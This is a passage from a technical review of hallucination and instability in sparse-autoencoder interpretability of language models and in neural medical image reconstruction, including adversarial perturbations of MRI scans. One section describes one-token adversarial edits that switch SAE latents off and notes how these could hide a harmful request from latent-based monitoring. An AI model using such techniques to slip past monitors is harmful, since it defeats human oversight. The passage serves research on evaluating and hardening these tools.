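A large dictionary also produces impressive latents by luck. Suppose a researcher looks for a latent that detects sarcasm and uses a test that a meaningless latent passes one time in a thousand. Among 73,728 meaningless latents, the expected number that pass is

$$73{,}728 \times 0.001 \approx 74 .$$

If a paper showed the best few of these, the SAE would appear to have found sarcasm. To expect fewer than one false match, the researcher would need a test that a meaningless latent passes less than once in 73,728 attempts.

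In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose signals predicted the emotions in the pictures, because the analysis tested many locations without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) deliberately repeats this mistake with a randomly initialized version of BERT, an early language model from Google. Across 300 sentences from film reviews, some components of the model's activations correlated with whether the review was positive. Correcting for the number of tests would remove such weak correlations.

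Testing the 74 latents again on new text would also remove most lucky matches, since the chance that even one of them passes a second time is about 7%. But some accidental matches would hold up on new text. Among 73,728 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the one closest to any given feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.09 with it, roughly four times the typical value. The latent with that direction responds slightly more when the feature is present, whatever the text. Because the probing test picks the best latent for each concept, Korznikov and colleagues suspect that the size of the dictionary inflates the test's scores. Any such inflation would persist on new text, but a comparison with a random dictionary of the same size can correct for it.

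Such comparisons can take much less compute than training new SAEs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests rotating the activations at random, resetting one block of the network or shuffling the labels, and several of these controls need at most one run of the model. Twenty random versions are enough for a basic significance test. If the real result beats all of them, the p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05.

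### The interpretability illusion in BERT

People usually label a latent by reading the passages that activate it most strongly, and selecting passages this way can produce a pattern on its own. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) discovered this problem before SAEs became popular, in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They ran more than 600,000 sentences from four collections through a trained BERT and looked at the ten that most strongly activated a given neuron in its last layer.

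Neuron 221 responded most strongly to Quora questions about the meaning of songs. The Wikipedia sentences it responded to most strongly began with dates and described historical events, and those from novels described someone taking an object out of a bag or pocket. Each collection on its own would have suggested a clear but different meaning for the neuron.

The researchers then asked annotators to look for patterns in sets of ten sentences without telling them how each set had been chosen. Two annotators both found a pattern for 80% of neurons and 82% of random directions, which correspond to nothing specific in the network. They both found one in only 14% of the sets picked at random. The patterns were therefore mostly real similarities between the sentences, but they were not evidence that the neuron had a special meaning.

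Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to the geometry of the activations. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences that score highest along any direction tend to resemble one another. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region, and a different group of similar sentences scores highest in each. Annotators also contributed, since some found patterns far more readily than others.

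Some directions did show a consistent pattern across datasets. The researchers divided the sentences into five groups by how strongly they activated a neuron and counted common words in each group. For 1.9% of neuron-word pairs, the word's frequency changed steadily across the groups in all four datasets, far more than chance would produce. The researchers recommend testing any interpretation on several datasets.

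Auto-interpretability scores guard against part of this illusion because they test a description on new passages, but the test can still be easy. Korznikov and colleagues tested each description on 100 passages. Half activated the latent, and the rest were random passages that did not. If the passages that activate a latent all come from novels, the description "fiction" could distinguish them well from random web text, even if the latent responds to something else in those novels.

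### Concepts found in noise

Experiments on meaningless input are hard to interpret if random directions can produce readable latents. In *From Noise to Narrative*, Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025) fed 1.3 million images of Gaussian noise to CLIP, a trained vision model that matches images with text. They trained one SAE per layer on the resulting activations, each with 49,152 latents, and then used 50,000 ordinary photographs to see what the latents responded to.

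Many latents had coherent meanings. In the last layer, one responded to elephants, one to jack-o'-lanterns and one to cat faces. Suresh and colleagues counted a latent as interpretable if the 16 photographs that activated it most had similar enough labels. They also tested whether adding a latent's direction to the activations would change CLIP's label for a neutral image to that latent's concept. For some latents, this worked on all 32 test images. They conclude that the model imposes familiar concepts on inputs that have no content.

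The photographs complicate that conclusion, because the elephant latent was named for the elephant pictures that activate it, not for anything found in the noise. CLIP has learned to place similar pictures close together, so its activations may well have the same geometry that made random directions in BERT look meaningful. Korznikov and colleagues compared SAEs trained on photographs with completely random ones in a CLIP model of the same design. Some trained latents were clearer than the random ones, but in two of the four layers many of the trained latents were ambiguous.

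The steering test is stronger evidence because it shows that CLIP's later layers link the direction to elephants. That link comes from CLIP's training on real images, so it would exist even if noise never activated anything like an elephant. The SAE may have found the direction by chance.

The best explanation may be that the directions get their meaning from the model, while the SAE and the choice of top photographs make it look as if the meaning came from the noise. Two further controls would help test this. If random directions in CLIP passed the same tests as often as the latents did, the SAE would have learned nothing special from the noise. Training an SAE on noise activations from a CLIP with random weights would show how much the result depends on the model's training. The noise activations do show some sign of real structure, because SAEs trained from two different random starts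 shared 14% to 35% of their concepts, depending on the layer.

In another experiment, Suresh and colleagues trained SAEs on normal inputs and then tested them on scrambled ones. Shuffling the words of a text raised the number of active latents in one layer of Pythia-160M from 68 to 149. They take this to mean that the model represents more concepts when its input makes less sense. But the SAE was trained to reconstruct activations from normal text, and it may simply need more latents to approximate unfamiliar ones.

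The same experiment with images is less convincing. Cutting photographs into small squares and shuffling the squares added 38 active latents in the most affected layer, an increase of only 4%. These image SAEs were also hardly sparse, using between 758 and 1,142 latents at a time for activations with 768 dimensions. Since 768 independent directions are enough to build any such activation exactly, the sparsity assumption did little to determine which latents were active.

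Latents can be useful for prediction even if their labels are wrong. Suresh and colleagues had Gemma 2B summarize 1,006 articles and used the latents active on each article to predict whether the summary would contain invented claims. They correctly predicted whether a summary would be above or below the median for invented claims 73% of the time. Among the worst quarter of summaries, setting ten of the most predictive latents to zero lowered the average hallucination score from 0.91 to 0.72. Some of this improvement may come from selecting the worst cases, since almost any change to an extremely bad summary is likely to make it less bad. Setting ten random latents to zero would show how much of the improvement comes from this selection.

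## Changes of result under small perturbations and retraining

Researchers can also test a result by changing something that should hardly matter, such as one word of the input or the random starting values for training. If the result changes a lot, it is unstable.

Whether a method is stable does not determine whether it hallucinates, as the earlier pixel examples showed. SAEs can have either problem. A latent that responds to French but is labeled "cooking" may fire on the same passages every time, while a correctly labeled latent may be so close to its threshold that adding a comma turns it off.

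### Six networks and three kinds of change

The debate about stability in imaging intensified with *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction* (Antun, Renna and colleagues, 2020), which tested six networks with three kinds of change. The first was an almost invisible perturbation of the scan, designed to do as much damage as possible. The second was a small, clearly visible detail, such as playing-card symbols or the words "CAN U SEE IT". The third was more data than the network had trained with. The paper also ran a sparse method on the same data to check that any failure came from the network and not from an ambiguous problem.

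The table summarizes the results. A dash means that the main article reports none.

| Network | Training images | Tiny perturbation | Inserted detail | More data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep MRI | Hearts (MRI) | Severe artifacts | Recovered | Better image |
| AUTOMAP | Brains (MRI) | Severe artifacts | Recovered | Cannot accept more |
| MRI-VN | Knees (MRI) | Severe artifacts | Partly degraded | No improvement |
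| Med 50 | Patients (CT) | Moderately unstable | – | Worse image |
| Ell 50 | Ellipses (CT) | – | Lost | Much worse image |
| DAGAN | Brains (MRI) | – | Badly blurred | Worse image |

Deep MRI and AUTOMAP recovered the inserted details best but were highly sensitive to tiny perturbations, as expected from the trade-off between accuracy and stability. Deep MRI reproduced the symbols and letters sharply even though its training data contained none. Ell 50's failure is less surprising because it was trained only on ellipses.

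The largest perturbation made Deep MRI's heart image almost unrecognizable, so a doctor would have rejected it. The smallest perturbation is more worrying because it was completely invisible in the original image and caused an artifact that was hard to dismiss as unphysical. With AUTOMAP, the perturbations made a small heart symbol in a brain image fade and then disappear into what looked like ordinary scanner noise. The sparse method was unaffected in these tests.

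The third kind of change matters because some scanners let the operator choose how much data to record. If a network has trained on a quarter of the frequencies and the operator records 35%, the image should improve, but it got worse with three of the five networks that could accept more data. Antun and colleagues conclude that a hospital might need hundreds of networks to cover all its settings.

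Antun and colleagues tested whether harmful perturbations are isolated by adding random noise to the smallest perturbation for Deep MRI. The noise was a quarter as large as the perturbation, and the artifact remained. Harmful perturbations therefore seem to fill a region around each one they found, but they say that estimating the chance of a perturbation falling in such a region in practice may be very difficult.

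### Attacking the classical methods too

The comparison with the sparse method was flawed because the researchers had designed the perturbations to damage the networks. Darestani and colleagues found that sparse methods are vulnerable too. They warn against ranking methods by such tests, because the search for damaging perturbations may find the worst case for one method and miss it for another.

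They also tested a more ordinary change, using methods tuned on one collection of knee scans to reconstruct knees from another. The networks and the sparse method lost similar amounts of accuracy. The sparse method doesn't train on images, but researchers still have to choose its settings, and the best settings differ between collections.

Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020), in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, compared more than 25 networks with total-variation minimization, a classical method that favors images with few changes in brightness. The tasks ranged from simple one-dimensional signals to real knee scans. For each method separately, they looked for the most damaging perturbation of a given size. In every scenario, they found networks that were at least as robust as the classical method. The networks also performed better under moderate or strong random noise.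 For both kinds of method, the worst perturbation did much more damage than random noise of the same size.

Genzel and colleagues attribute much of the difference from the earlier results to noise in training, which can make networks more stable. In one of their tests, the error of a network trained on noiseless measurements rose sharply when the perturbation reached about 15% of the size of the measurements, but the error of the same design trained with noise did not. They suspected that the networks in the earlier study had been trained without noise. A lack of training noise can't be the whole explanation, because Antun and colleagues list AUTOMAP as trained on noisy data, and it was one of the least stable networks.

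Another of their experiments shows that an artifact can come from the data rather than the network. On images of ellipses, a large perturbation made one network add ellipses that weren't in the original. The classical method produced the same ellipses from the same perturbed measurements. The perturbation had put evidence of extra ellipses into the data, and both methods correctly reconstructed them. In Antun and colleagues' tests, the sparse method showed no such artifacts, so the false structure there did come from the networks.

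Genzel and colleagues show that networks are not necessarily unstable and that classical methods have weaknesses too, but they do not claim that every network is stable.

### A false line that quality scores miss

Most of these studies looked for perturbations that make the image as wrong as possible. In *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026) instead tried to add one specific detail, a short white line in the middle of the image, and leave everything else unchanged. They used fastMRI scans of knees and brains and two standard networks, U-Net and E2E-VarNet.

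To measure the effect, they compared clean and perturbed scans before and after the network. Reconstructions made without a network were almost identical for the two, with an average PSNR of at least 50 dB in every dataset. After the network, the averages were between 26 and 42 dB. U-Net had the largest drop, from 62 to 26 dB on brains, which makes the squared error several thousand times as large. E2E-VarNet did much better on the same brains, with a PSNR of 42 dB and an SSIM of 0.98.

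The distortions often extended well beyond the line. Some reconstructed brains had what looked like extra sulci, and some knee joints changed shape. The scores show that the reconstructions changed, but they don't show how often the intended line appeared or how often a radiologist would have been misled. Buğday and colleagues themselves judged which structures looked like hallucinations.

They also tested whether a hospital could notice the problem. A hospital has no clean copy of a perturbed scan, so they compared each network's image with a total-variation reconstruction of the same data. If the network had invented something, the two images should have differed more than usual. But on PSNR, SSIM and a third standard score, the results for clean and perturbed scans overlapped almost completely. The overlap was somewhat smaller for SSIM with U-Net on brain scans, but still too large for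 reliable detection. The two methods probably produce such different images of any scan that a small false detail adds little to the total difference.

The test works only if total variation does not reproduce the false structure. With the ellipses, total variation did reproduce it, so comparing the two images could not reveal the problem. Buğday and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still disagree about whether classical methods are more stable.

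They also conclude that hallucinations can easily arise from noise alone. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because they designed every perturbation for its effect. Genzel and colleagues also found that the networks they tested were very resistant to random noise. The result about detection is stronger because it doesn't depend on how the false detail arose.

### One changed token and the active latents

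For an SAE, the corresponding test is to change the text slightly and see whether the same latents fire. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, call an SAE robust if texts with similar meanings activate similar latents and unrelated texts activate different ones. They compare two texts by their $k$ most active latents:

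$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|\,\mathcal{I}_k(\mathbf{z}) \cap \mathcal{I}_k(\mathbf{z}')\,|}{k} .$$

Here $\mathcal{I}_k(\mathbf{z})$ is the set of the $k$ strongest latents for a text. If $k = 50$ and the two texts share 15 of these latents, the overlap is 30%.

The researchers tested public SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B on pairs of short, unrelated texts. The four datasets paired harmful requests with harmless questions, business headlines with sports headlines, positive film reviews with negative ones, and sentences about art with sentences about science. They added the words "The previous sentence is about" to each text and used the activation at the end, where the model should have information about the whole sentence. To perturb a text, they could replace or add only one token.

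In the untargeted setting, the aim was to make the active latents differ as much as possible from those for the original text, and the overlap fell from 100% to between 20% and 30%. In the targeted setting, the aim was to make them resemble the latents for the unrelated text, and a one-token change could nearly double their overlap. In one case, replacing "sales" with "defenses" in "Federated sales decline in August" raised its overlap with a headline about the runner Hicham El Guerrouj from 27% to 61%.

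They also tried to switch individual latents on or off, and succeeded with more than 60% of those they selected. Switching a latent off worked about 90% of the time. For example, changing "Colgate to cut workforce" to "Colgate mycelium cut workforce" moved one latent from 4th place to 1,247th. They consistently failed only when trying to switch on the latents with the lowest values for a text, many of which probably never fire on anything.

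These changes could reflect changes in the model's activations. To check, Li and colleagues trained a linear probe on the activations for each dataset to recognize one broad property, such as whether a request was harmful. The probes were at least 90% accurate on the original texts, and the share of cases they missed rose by 0 to 4.5 percentage points on the changed texts. The model's summaries of the changed texts also rarely mentioned the inserted token. The researchers conclude that the attack disturbs the SAE's description much more than the model's activations.

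The probes support only part of this conclusion. A request usually remains harmful when one of its words becomes nonsense, so a probe for harmfulness should still detect it. The activation could have changed a lot in ways the probe doesn't detect. It would be fairer to train the same probe on the SAE's latents, or to measure how far the activation moved.

The overlap also counts weak and strong latents equally. Suppose 50 latents fire and 10 of them account for most of the activation. If different latents replace the other 40, the overlap falls to 20%, although the SAE still describes most of the activation in the same way.

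### Does one token barely change the meaning?

Li and colleagues cannot measure meaning directly, so they assume that it changes in proportion to the number of changed tokens. If $d_x$ is the number of tokens that have to change to turn one text into the other, and $d_c$ is the difference in meaning, the assumption is

$$L_1\, d_x \;\le\; d_c \;\le\; L_2\, d_x$$

for some positive constants $L_1$ and $L_2$. According to the right-hand side, changing one token can only change the meaning a little. But adding "not" to a sentence can reverse it. According to the left-hand side, changing many tokens must change the meaning a lot, yet two sentences can mean the same thing and have almost no words in common. With extreme enough constants the inequality may still hold, but it then says very little about any particular pair of texts.

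In one published example, some of the new latents may be correct, because "defenses" is a more natural word in sports news than "sales". In another, "Office Depot Sees Profit Below Views" becomes "Office UITableView Sees Profit Below Views", and the overlap with the original falls to 24%. This change removes the company's name and inserts a term from iPhone programming, so an SAE should not describe both headlines the same way.

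A second experiment avoids most of these objections. Li and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini write 50 versions of each text with one word replaced by a synonym. The average overlap between the top latents for the new versions and those for the original was between 66% and 73%, so roughly three in ten changed even though the meaning hardly did. But none of the individual latents they had selected switched on or off. Since these were the latents with the highest and lowest values for each text, the changes may be mostly among the weaker ones.

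The synonym test is the better guide for a researcher who wants to know what a text is about, because nobody in that setting is trying to fool the SAE. The nonsense words matter more for monitoring, because someone hiding a harmful request can accept an awkward sentence as long as the model still interprets it correctly and the relevant latent stays off.

### Latents that stay off on similar texts

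Even without an attack, a latent can fail to fire on texts that closely resemble the ones it normally fires on. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages on which a latent fires and had it write ten similar ones. A latent's sensitivity is the share of the new passages on which it fires. The method doesn't use a written description of the latent, so a bad description can't cause low sensitivity.

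They applied it to an SAE with about a million latents for Gemma-2-2B. Most latents scored well, but of 1,347 latents with an auto-interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on at most half of the new passages, and 23 fired on at most a fifth. The new passages might have been poor imitations, so people compared 62 passages that had failed to activate a latent with that latent's real examples. The raters judged 79% of these passages indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of passages that did activate the latent.

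The 82 latents are 6% of the well-described ones, but the share across the whole SAE is probably higher, because Tian and colleagues had already excluded 79% of the latents they sampled. Some of those fired too rarely to provide 15 examples. Others often stopped firing on their own examples when the researchers cut the surrounding text to ten tokens on either side, which may itself be a form of instability. In all seven SAE designs they tested, average sensitivity fell as the SAEs got wider. Feature absorption, which is also more common in wider SAEs, could explain part of this drop.

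### Training the same SAE twice

An SAE's weights start as random numbers generated from a number called the seed. If the dictionary reflects the model, a different seed should give roughly the same latents in a different order. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changing only the seed.

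Each latent in one SAE was paired with a latent in the other so that the average similarity was as high as possible, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both. Two SAEs with about 32,000 latents for a layer of Pythia-160M shared 42% of them. Two SAEs with 131,000 latents for a layer of Llama-3-8B shared 30%.

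Across nine SAEs trained on the Pythia model with different seeds, about 35% of one SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of appearing in each new SAE, only about 1% would be missing from all eight ($0.58^8 \approx 0.013$). So some latents recur across runs, while others seem to be specific to one run.

Many of the unshared latents had descriptions that were vague or predicted their firing poorly, but some were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87. The latent paired with it in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words, and the two had a similarity of only 0.10. Either the second SAE missed a real feature or the first found a readable pattern that isn't a feature, and comparing seeds can't determine which.

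### Designs that agree more often

Paulo and Belrose found less agreement in larger dictionaries and in SAEs with more active latents, and more agreement after longer training. SAEs with the ordinary sparsity penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs. This helps explain why more than 90% of latents reappeared in earlier studies of GPT-2, which used the ordinary penalty and smaller dictionaries.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Position*. They argue that researchers should routinely report agreement between runs, and that good agreement is achievable. They measure it by the average similarity of paired decoder directions. TopK SAEs with about 16,000 latents for Pythia-160M reached 0.80, and TopK and BatchTopK SAEs agreed more between runs than all the other designs, including SAEs trained with the ordinary penalty.

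Part of the disagreement comes from the measurements. An average similarity of 0.80 could come from three quarters of the latents matching at 0.95 and the rest at 0.35, so it doesn't mean that 80% of latents reappear. Song and colleagues also chose, for each design, the settings that gave the most agreement. Many latents in their SAEs with the ordinary penalty almost never fired, which lowered the average. In their TopK SAEs, similarity rose from 0.51 for the rarest latents to 0.96 for the most common.

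Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, did the largest of these studies. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and checked how often each latent had a match, with a similarity of at least 0.7, in the other 95. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of them. They then compared designs with the same dictionary size:

| Design | L0 | Explained variance | Latents in at least 95% of runs | Latents in at most 5% of runs |
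|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sparsity penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 9.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 9.7% |

In this table, the designs with the best reconstruction are the least reproducible, but reconstruction and reproducibility don't always conflict. At the same explained variance of 0.902, 11.8% of TopK latents were unstable (present in at most 5% of runs), compared with 3.8% for JumpReLU. More training didn't eliminate the unstable TopK latents, whose share leveled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

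The unstable latents fired less often, on 0.18% of tokens on average compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. To allow for this, the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, but removing the unstable ones still had a much smaller effect on both the reconstruction and the model's predictions. Descriptions of unstable latents were also more likely to mention fragments of words.

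Researchers can use this difference to build a better dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept the ones that reappeared most often and briefly trained the resulting SAE. It had far fewer unstable latents than an ordinary SAE and reconstructed activations almost as well. The method requires training several SAEs first, which takes a lot of compute for a large model.

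### Why disagreement does not prove a latent false

Two runs can describe the same real structure with different latents. Suppose a model represents the time of day as a position on a circle in a plane. One SAE might cover the plane with three latents at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another with three at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Each latent is 60 degrees from its nearest counterpart, a cosine similarity of 0.5. This is below the usual threshold for a match, so the two SAEs appear to share no latents, even though both can reconstruct every position in the plane.

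Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. The unstable latents of different SAEs had different directions but lay in similar regions of activation space, so the region's main directions, estimated from one run, also fitted the unstable latents from another. They then reproduced the effect with artificial data containing 100 known features in 32 dimensions, of which 80 had unrelated directions and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs found the 80 almost every time, but latents for the other 20 features, which were just as real, reappeared only about a quarter of the time. These latents also matched the true features poorly. In this case, disagreement between runs was a correct sign that the separate directions were unreliable, but it would have been wrong to conclude that the SAEs had invented the plane.

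Surplus latents can also reduce agreement between runs even when an SAE has found every true feature. In one of Song and colleagues' tests, the data contained 80 features and the SAE had 160 latents. The best match for each true feature had an average similarity of 0.95, but the agreement between runs was only 0.77 because different runs used the 80 surplus latents differently.

Two training runs of an SAE with too few latents could disagree even if every latent in both is correct. If a model has 100,000 features and the SAE has only 16,000 latents, each run could learn a different subset of the features.

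### Why agreement does not prove a latent true

Agreement between seeds helps distinguish SAEs trained on a random network from SAEs trained on a real one, a test that auto-interpretability scores fail. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, few latents reappeared from run to run, although the latents' descriptions could still score well. This also weakens the suggestion that SAEs on random networks find clean features inherited from the input tokens, because if they did, different runs should find the same features.

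But a new seed changes only the starting point. The runs still minimize the same loss, so any error that lowers it is likely to recur. Because of feature absorption, for example, a latent for words that start with S could miss "short" in every run. SAEs with too low an L0 could also learn nearly the same mixed directions each time. High agreement between SAEs trained with the ordinary sparsity penalty is therefore not evidence that they are more accurate.

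The runs also use the same text, so a dataset direction, such as the latent for Wikipedia's citation syntax, could appear in all of them. Both Paulo and Belrose, and Gerasimov and colleagues, kept the training data in the same order. This isolates the effect of the seed, but it means that comparing the runs can't detect errors that depend on the data. Training on different texts would test for some of these errors, and using data with planted features would allow a direct check of whether the recurring latents are correct.

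Google DeepMind's researchers told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the original Gemma Scope collection had started from the same random seed. Other researchers had used that collection to match latents between neighboring layers of Gemma and found good agreement. Many SAE directions move only a little from their random starting positions, so some of those matches may come from the shared seed rather than from the model.

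## Detecting and regulating false details in medical imaging

Developers can check for false details before a product goes on sale by comparing its images with complete scans. A hospital that runs an accelerated scan has no complete scan for comparison, but researchers can still work out which details the recorded data don't determine.

### Hallucination maps

An ordinary error map subtracts the true image from the reconstruction, so it shows all errors together, whatever their cause. Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues (2020), in *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction*, separate errors by cause. Their method takes the measurements, the forward operator, the reconstruction and the true image, and divides both images into a part that the measurements determine and a part in the null space. The null space here also includes anything the scanner records too weakly to distinguish from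 noise.

This produces two maps. The measurement-space map compares the first part of the reconstruction with an image calculated directly from the data, without a prior. The null-space map compares the second part with the truth:

$$\text{null-space map} = \hat{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{null}} - \mathbf{x}_{\text{null}} .$$

Suppose the sensor from the two-pixel example reads 4, the true image is (2, 2), and a network outputs (3, 2). The error map is (1, 0), which puts the whole error in the first pixel. It is the sum of a measurement-space map, (0.5, 0.5), and a null-space map, (0.5, −0.5). Anyone could find and correct the measurement-space error from the reading alone, because the output's pixels add up to 5 instead of 4. The null-space error comes from the network's prior, and only someone who knows the true image can see it.

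The null-space map is blank wherever a reconstruction has no null-space component. By this definition, a method that adds no such component never hallucinates, even if its image is missing a lesion.

Bhadra and colleagues tried the maps on simulated MRI scans that kept a third of the frequencies. They trained a U-Net on 2,500 brain images of adults and tested it on 69 images of other adults and 69 images of children from an epilepsy study. The children's images also came from different scanners. They compared the U-Net with total variation and an untrained network fitted to each scan separately.

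On one child's brain, the U-Net added distinct false structures that the other two methods did not, and the null-space map highlighted them. Within the areas that each method's maps flagged, the U-Net's median SSIM fell from 0.84 for adults to 0.75 for children, while total variation's rose from 0.71 to 0.73 and the untrained network's rose from 0.73 to 0.76. Training therefore gave the U-Net a clear advantage only on adult brains, which resembled its training data. The comparison between methods is rough, because each method's score covers different areas of the image.

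In another case, all three methods produced the same false structure. It appeared in the error map but not in the null-space map, because noise in the measurements had caused it. A developer who saw only the error map might have tried to remove it by retraining the network.

To turn a map into a list of suspicious areas, the researchers smoothed it, kept the strongest 5% of values and dropped areas smaller than 100 pixels. With a percentage cutoff, even a very good reconstruction will usually have some flagged areas. Bhadra and colleagues do not claim their procedure is the best, and Kc and colleagues note that there is no general rule for choosing the cutoff.

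### Comparing small patches by frequency

Kc and colleagues wanted a test that doesn't require the forward operator, which manufacturers may not disclose. Theirs is called scanning Fourier ring correlation, or sFRC. It takes a reconstruction and a reference image from a complete scan and cuts both into small patches at the same positions. It then breaks each patch down into spatial frequencies and measures how well the two patches agree at each frequency $q$:

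$$\text{FRC}(q) = \frac{\sum_{r \in q} F_1(r)\, F_2^*(r)}{\sqrt{\sum_{r \in q} |F_1(r)|^2 \, \sum_{r \in q} |F_2(r)|^2}} .$$

$F_1$ and $F_2$ are the Fourier transforms of the two patches, the star marks the complex conjugate, and each sum runs over a ring of components with about the same frequency. A value of 1 means the patches match at that frequency, and 0 means they are unrelated.

Low frequencies describe the blurred outline of a patch, which networks usually get right. The highest frequencies are mostly noise, so they differ even between two good images. Kc and colleagues expected hallucinations to appear at the frequencies in between. sFRC therefore finds the frequency at which agreement first falls below a set level and flags the patch if that frequency is below a second limit, the hallucination threshold.

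For sharpening CT images, the researchers consulted a medical officer and marked three kinds of known error in five images: false plaques, indentations and distorted structures. In the marked patches, each 64 pixels wide, the highest frequency at which agreement fell below the required 0.5 was 0.35 cycles per millimeter. They used this as the threshold, then relaxed it to 0.33, which is about 32% of the highest frequency in the image.

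They then tested two networks on 188 images of one patient, each reconstructed in a smooth and a sharp version. The first network had been trained only on smooth images.

| Method | PSNR, sharp images | Patches flagged, sharp | Patches flagged, smooth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolation, no network | 32.9 dB | 39.0% | 36.8% |
| First network | 33.7 dB | 6.5% | 3.7% |
| Second network | 36.1 dB | 7.5% | 4.2% |

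The second network had better PSNR and SSIM than the first, but sFRC flagged slightly more of its patches. Kc and colleagues say the second network may have hallucinated more, or sFRC may have raised more false alarms. Some of the errors could matter to a patient. In one image, the first network turned fat into air, and radiologists look for even small amounts of air where there shouldn't be any.

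The top row shows that sFRC can flag a patch that contains nothing invented. Interpolation only blends neighboring pixels, so it can't add a loop of bowel, yet sFRC flagged ten times as many patches from interpolation as from the first network on smooth images. The test responds to lost detail as well as false detail, so the flag rates don't measure how often a network adds something.

The MRI results have the same pattern. With a third of the data, sFRC flagged 31% of patches in images calculated without a network, 22% after a U-Net and 21% with total variation. With complete data, it flagged 1%. The U-Net therefore removed some errors caused by the missing data, but its images were still far from the quality of a complete scan. These percentages come from only 196 patches in four scans.

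Kc and colleagues had set the MRI thresholds by matching sFRC to the hallucination maps of Bhadra and colleagues on a fifth scan. The two methods agreed on most areas in the other four. This shows that the thresholds carried over to new scans, but it is weak evidence that either method is right, because the researchers had adjusted one to match the other. Both missed a place where the brain's grooves and gray matter thickness had changed. However, a medical officer confirmed that almost all the patches sFRC flagged in these scans contained some abnormality.

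sFRC can also miss an error that extends over several patches, because each patch may contain too little of it. In the CT series, it flagged some of these errors in neighboring slices.

### Unusually large errors in edges and textures

*CHEM* (Li, Rosellon-Inclan and colleagues, 2025) looks for false structure in wavelet coefficients instead of pixels or patches. Each coefficient describes how strongly an edge or texture of a certain size appears at a certain place. A false edge affects a few coefficients strongly, while ordinary noise affects many slightly.

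The method needs a trained network and two sets of examples with known true images. On the first set, it finds an error margin for each coefficient that contains the true value about 99% of the time. This step is called conformal calibration. It makes no assumption about the shape of the errors, but it does require new images to come from the same source as the calibration images. On the second set, each coefficient $j$ gets the score

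$$\min\!\left\{ \max\!\left( |\hat{c}_j - c_j| - R_j,\ 0 \right),\ 1 \right\},$$

where $\hat{c}_j$ is the network's value, $c_j$ the true value and $R_j$ the margin. If the network's value is 5, the margin is 2 and the true value is 4, the score is 0. If the true value is 2.4, the error exceeds the margin by 0.6, and that is the score. The average over all coefficients and images is the network's overall result.

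Li and colleagues tested CHEM on images of galaxies and ordinary photographs, and left medical images to future work. On the galaxies, a small network called Learnlets had about the same mean squared error as a U-Net but a much better CHEM score. The U-Net's CHEM score also got worse late in training, while its training loss was still falling.

CHEM's margins come from the network's own errors, so the score is better at finding rare, extreme errors than recurring ones. If a network makes the same large error in 5% of images, calibration widens the margin until it covers most of those errors, and they add little or nothing to the score.

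Li and colleagues also compared their map, CHEM, with a null-space map and a map of the network's estimated uncertainty. For one galaxy, they took the 1% of pixels with the highest values in each map. Of the pixels selected from either CHEM or the null-space map, only 3% to 5% were selected from both, compared with the 0.5% expected by chance. The uncertainty map was spread almost evenly over the image. Li and colleagues point out that researchers have no agreed set of true hallucinations to judge the maps by, so the weak overlap doesn't show which map is better.

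### Limits that apply without a true image

In 2026, Iagaru and colleagues proposed methods for cases where the true image is unknown. They begin with the feasible set, which contains every realistic image that could have produced the recorded data, allowing for noise. Its diameter is the distance between its two most different images.

In the earlier example where the only possible images were (3, 1) and (2, 2), the diameter is 1.41, and half of it is the smallest possible worst-case error of 0.71. A method that always outputs a realistic image that fits the data can't be wrong by more than the full 1.41. In general, for a feasible set $F_{\mathbf{y}}$,

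$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{diam}(F_{\mathbf{y}}) \;\le\; \text{worst-case error} \;\le\; \text{diam}(F_{\mathbf{y}}) .$$

The lower limit holds for every method, but the upper limit holds only for methods whose output is realistic and fits the data. For those methods, the upper limit also restricts the size of any false detail they add.

Any method that returns a single realistic image that fits the data runs this risk, because some other image in the feasible set is at least half the set's diameter away from the one it returns. If that other image is the patient's, the difference is a false detail. A method can avoid the risk by returning several different images, or a compromise such as (2.5, 1.5) that matches no realistic image. Otherwise, the only remedy is to take more measurements, which shrinks the feasible set.

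An experiment with handwritten digits shows how noise affects this limit. Iagaru and colleagues trained networks to enlarge small, blurred images of digits, leaving every 1, 3 and 4 out of the training images. Without noise, every image in the collection had a different small version, and the network produced no hallucinations in the first 100 test images, even on digits it had never seen. With noise, some small versions became indistinguishable, and the networks produced some wrong digits. The network trained with the most noise did this most often.

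### When accuracy on one image is an error on another

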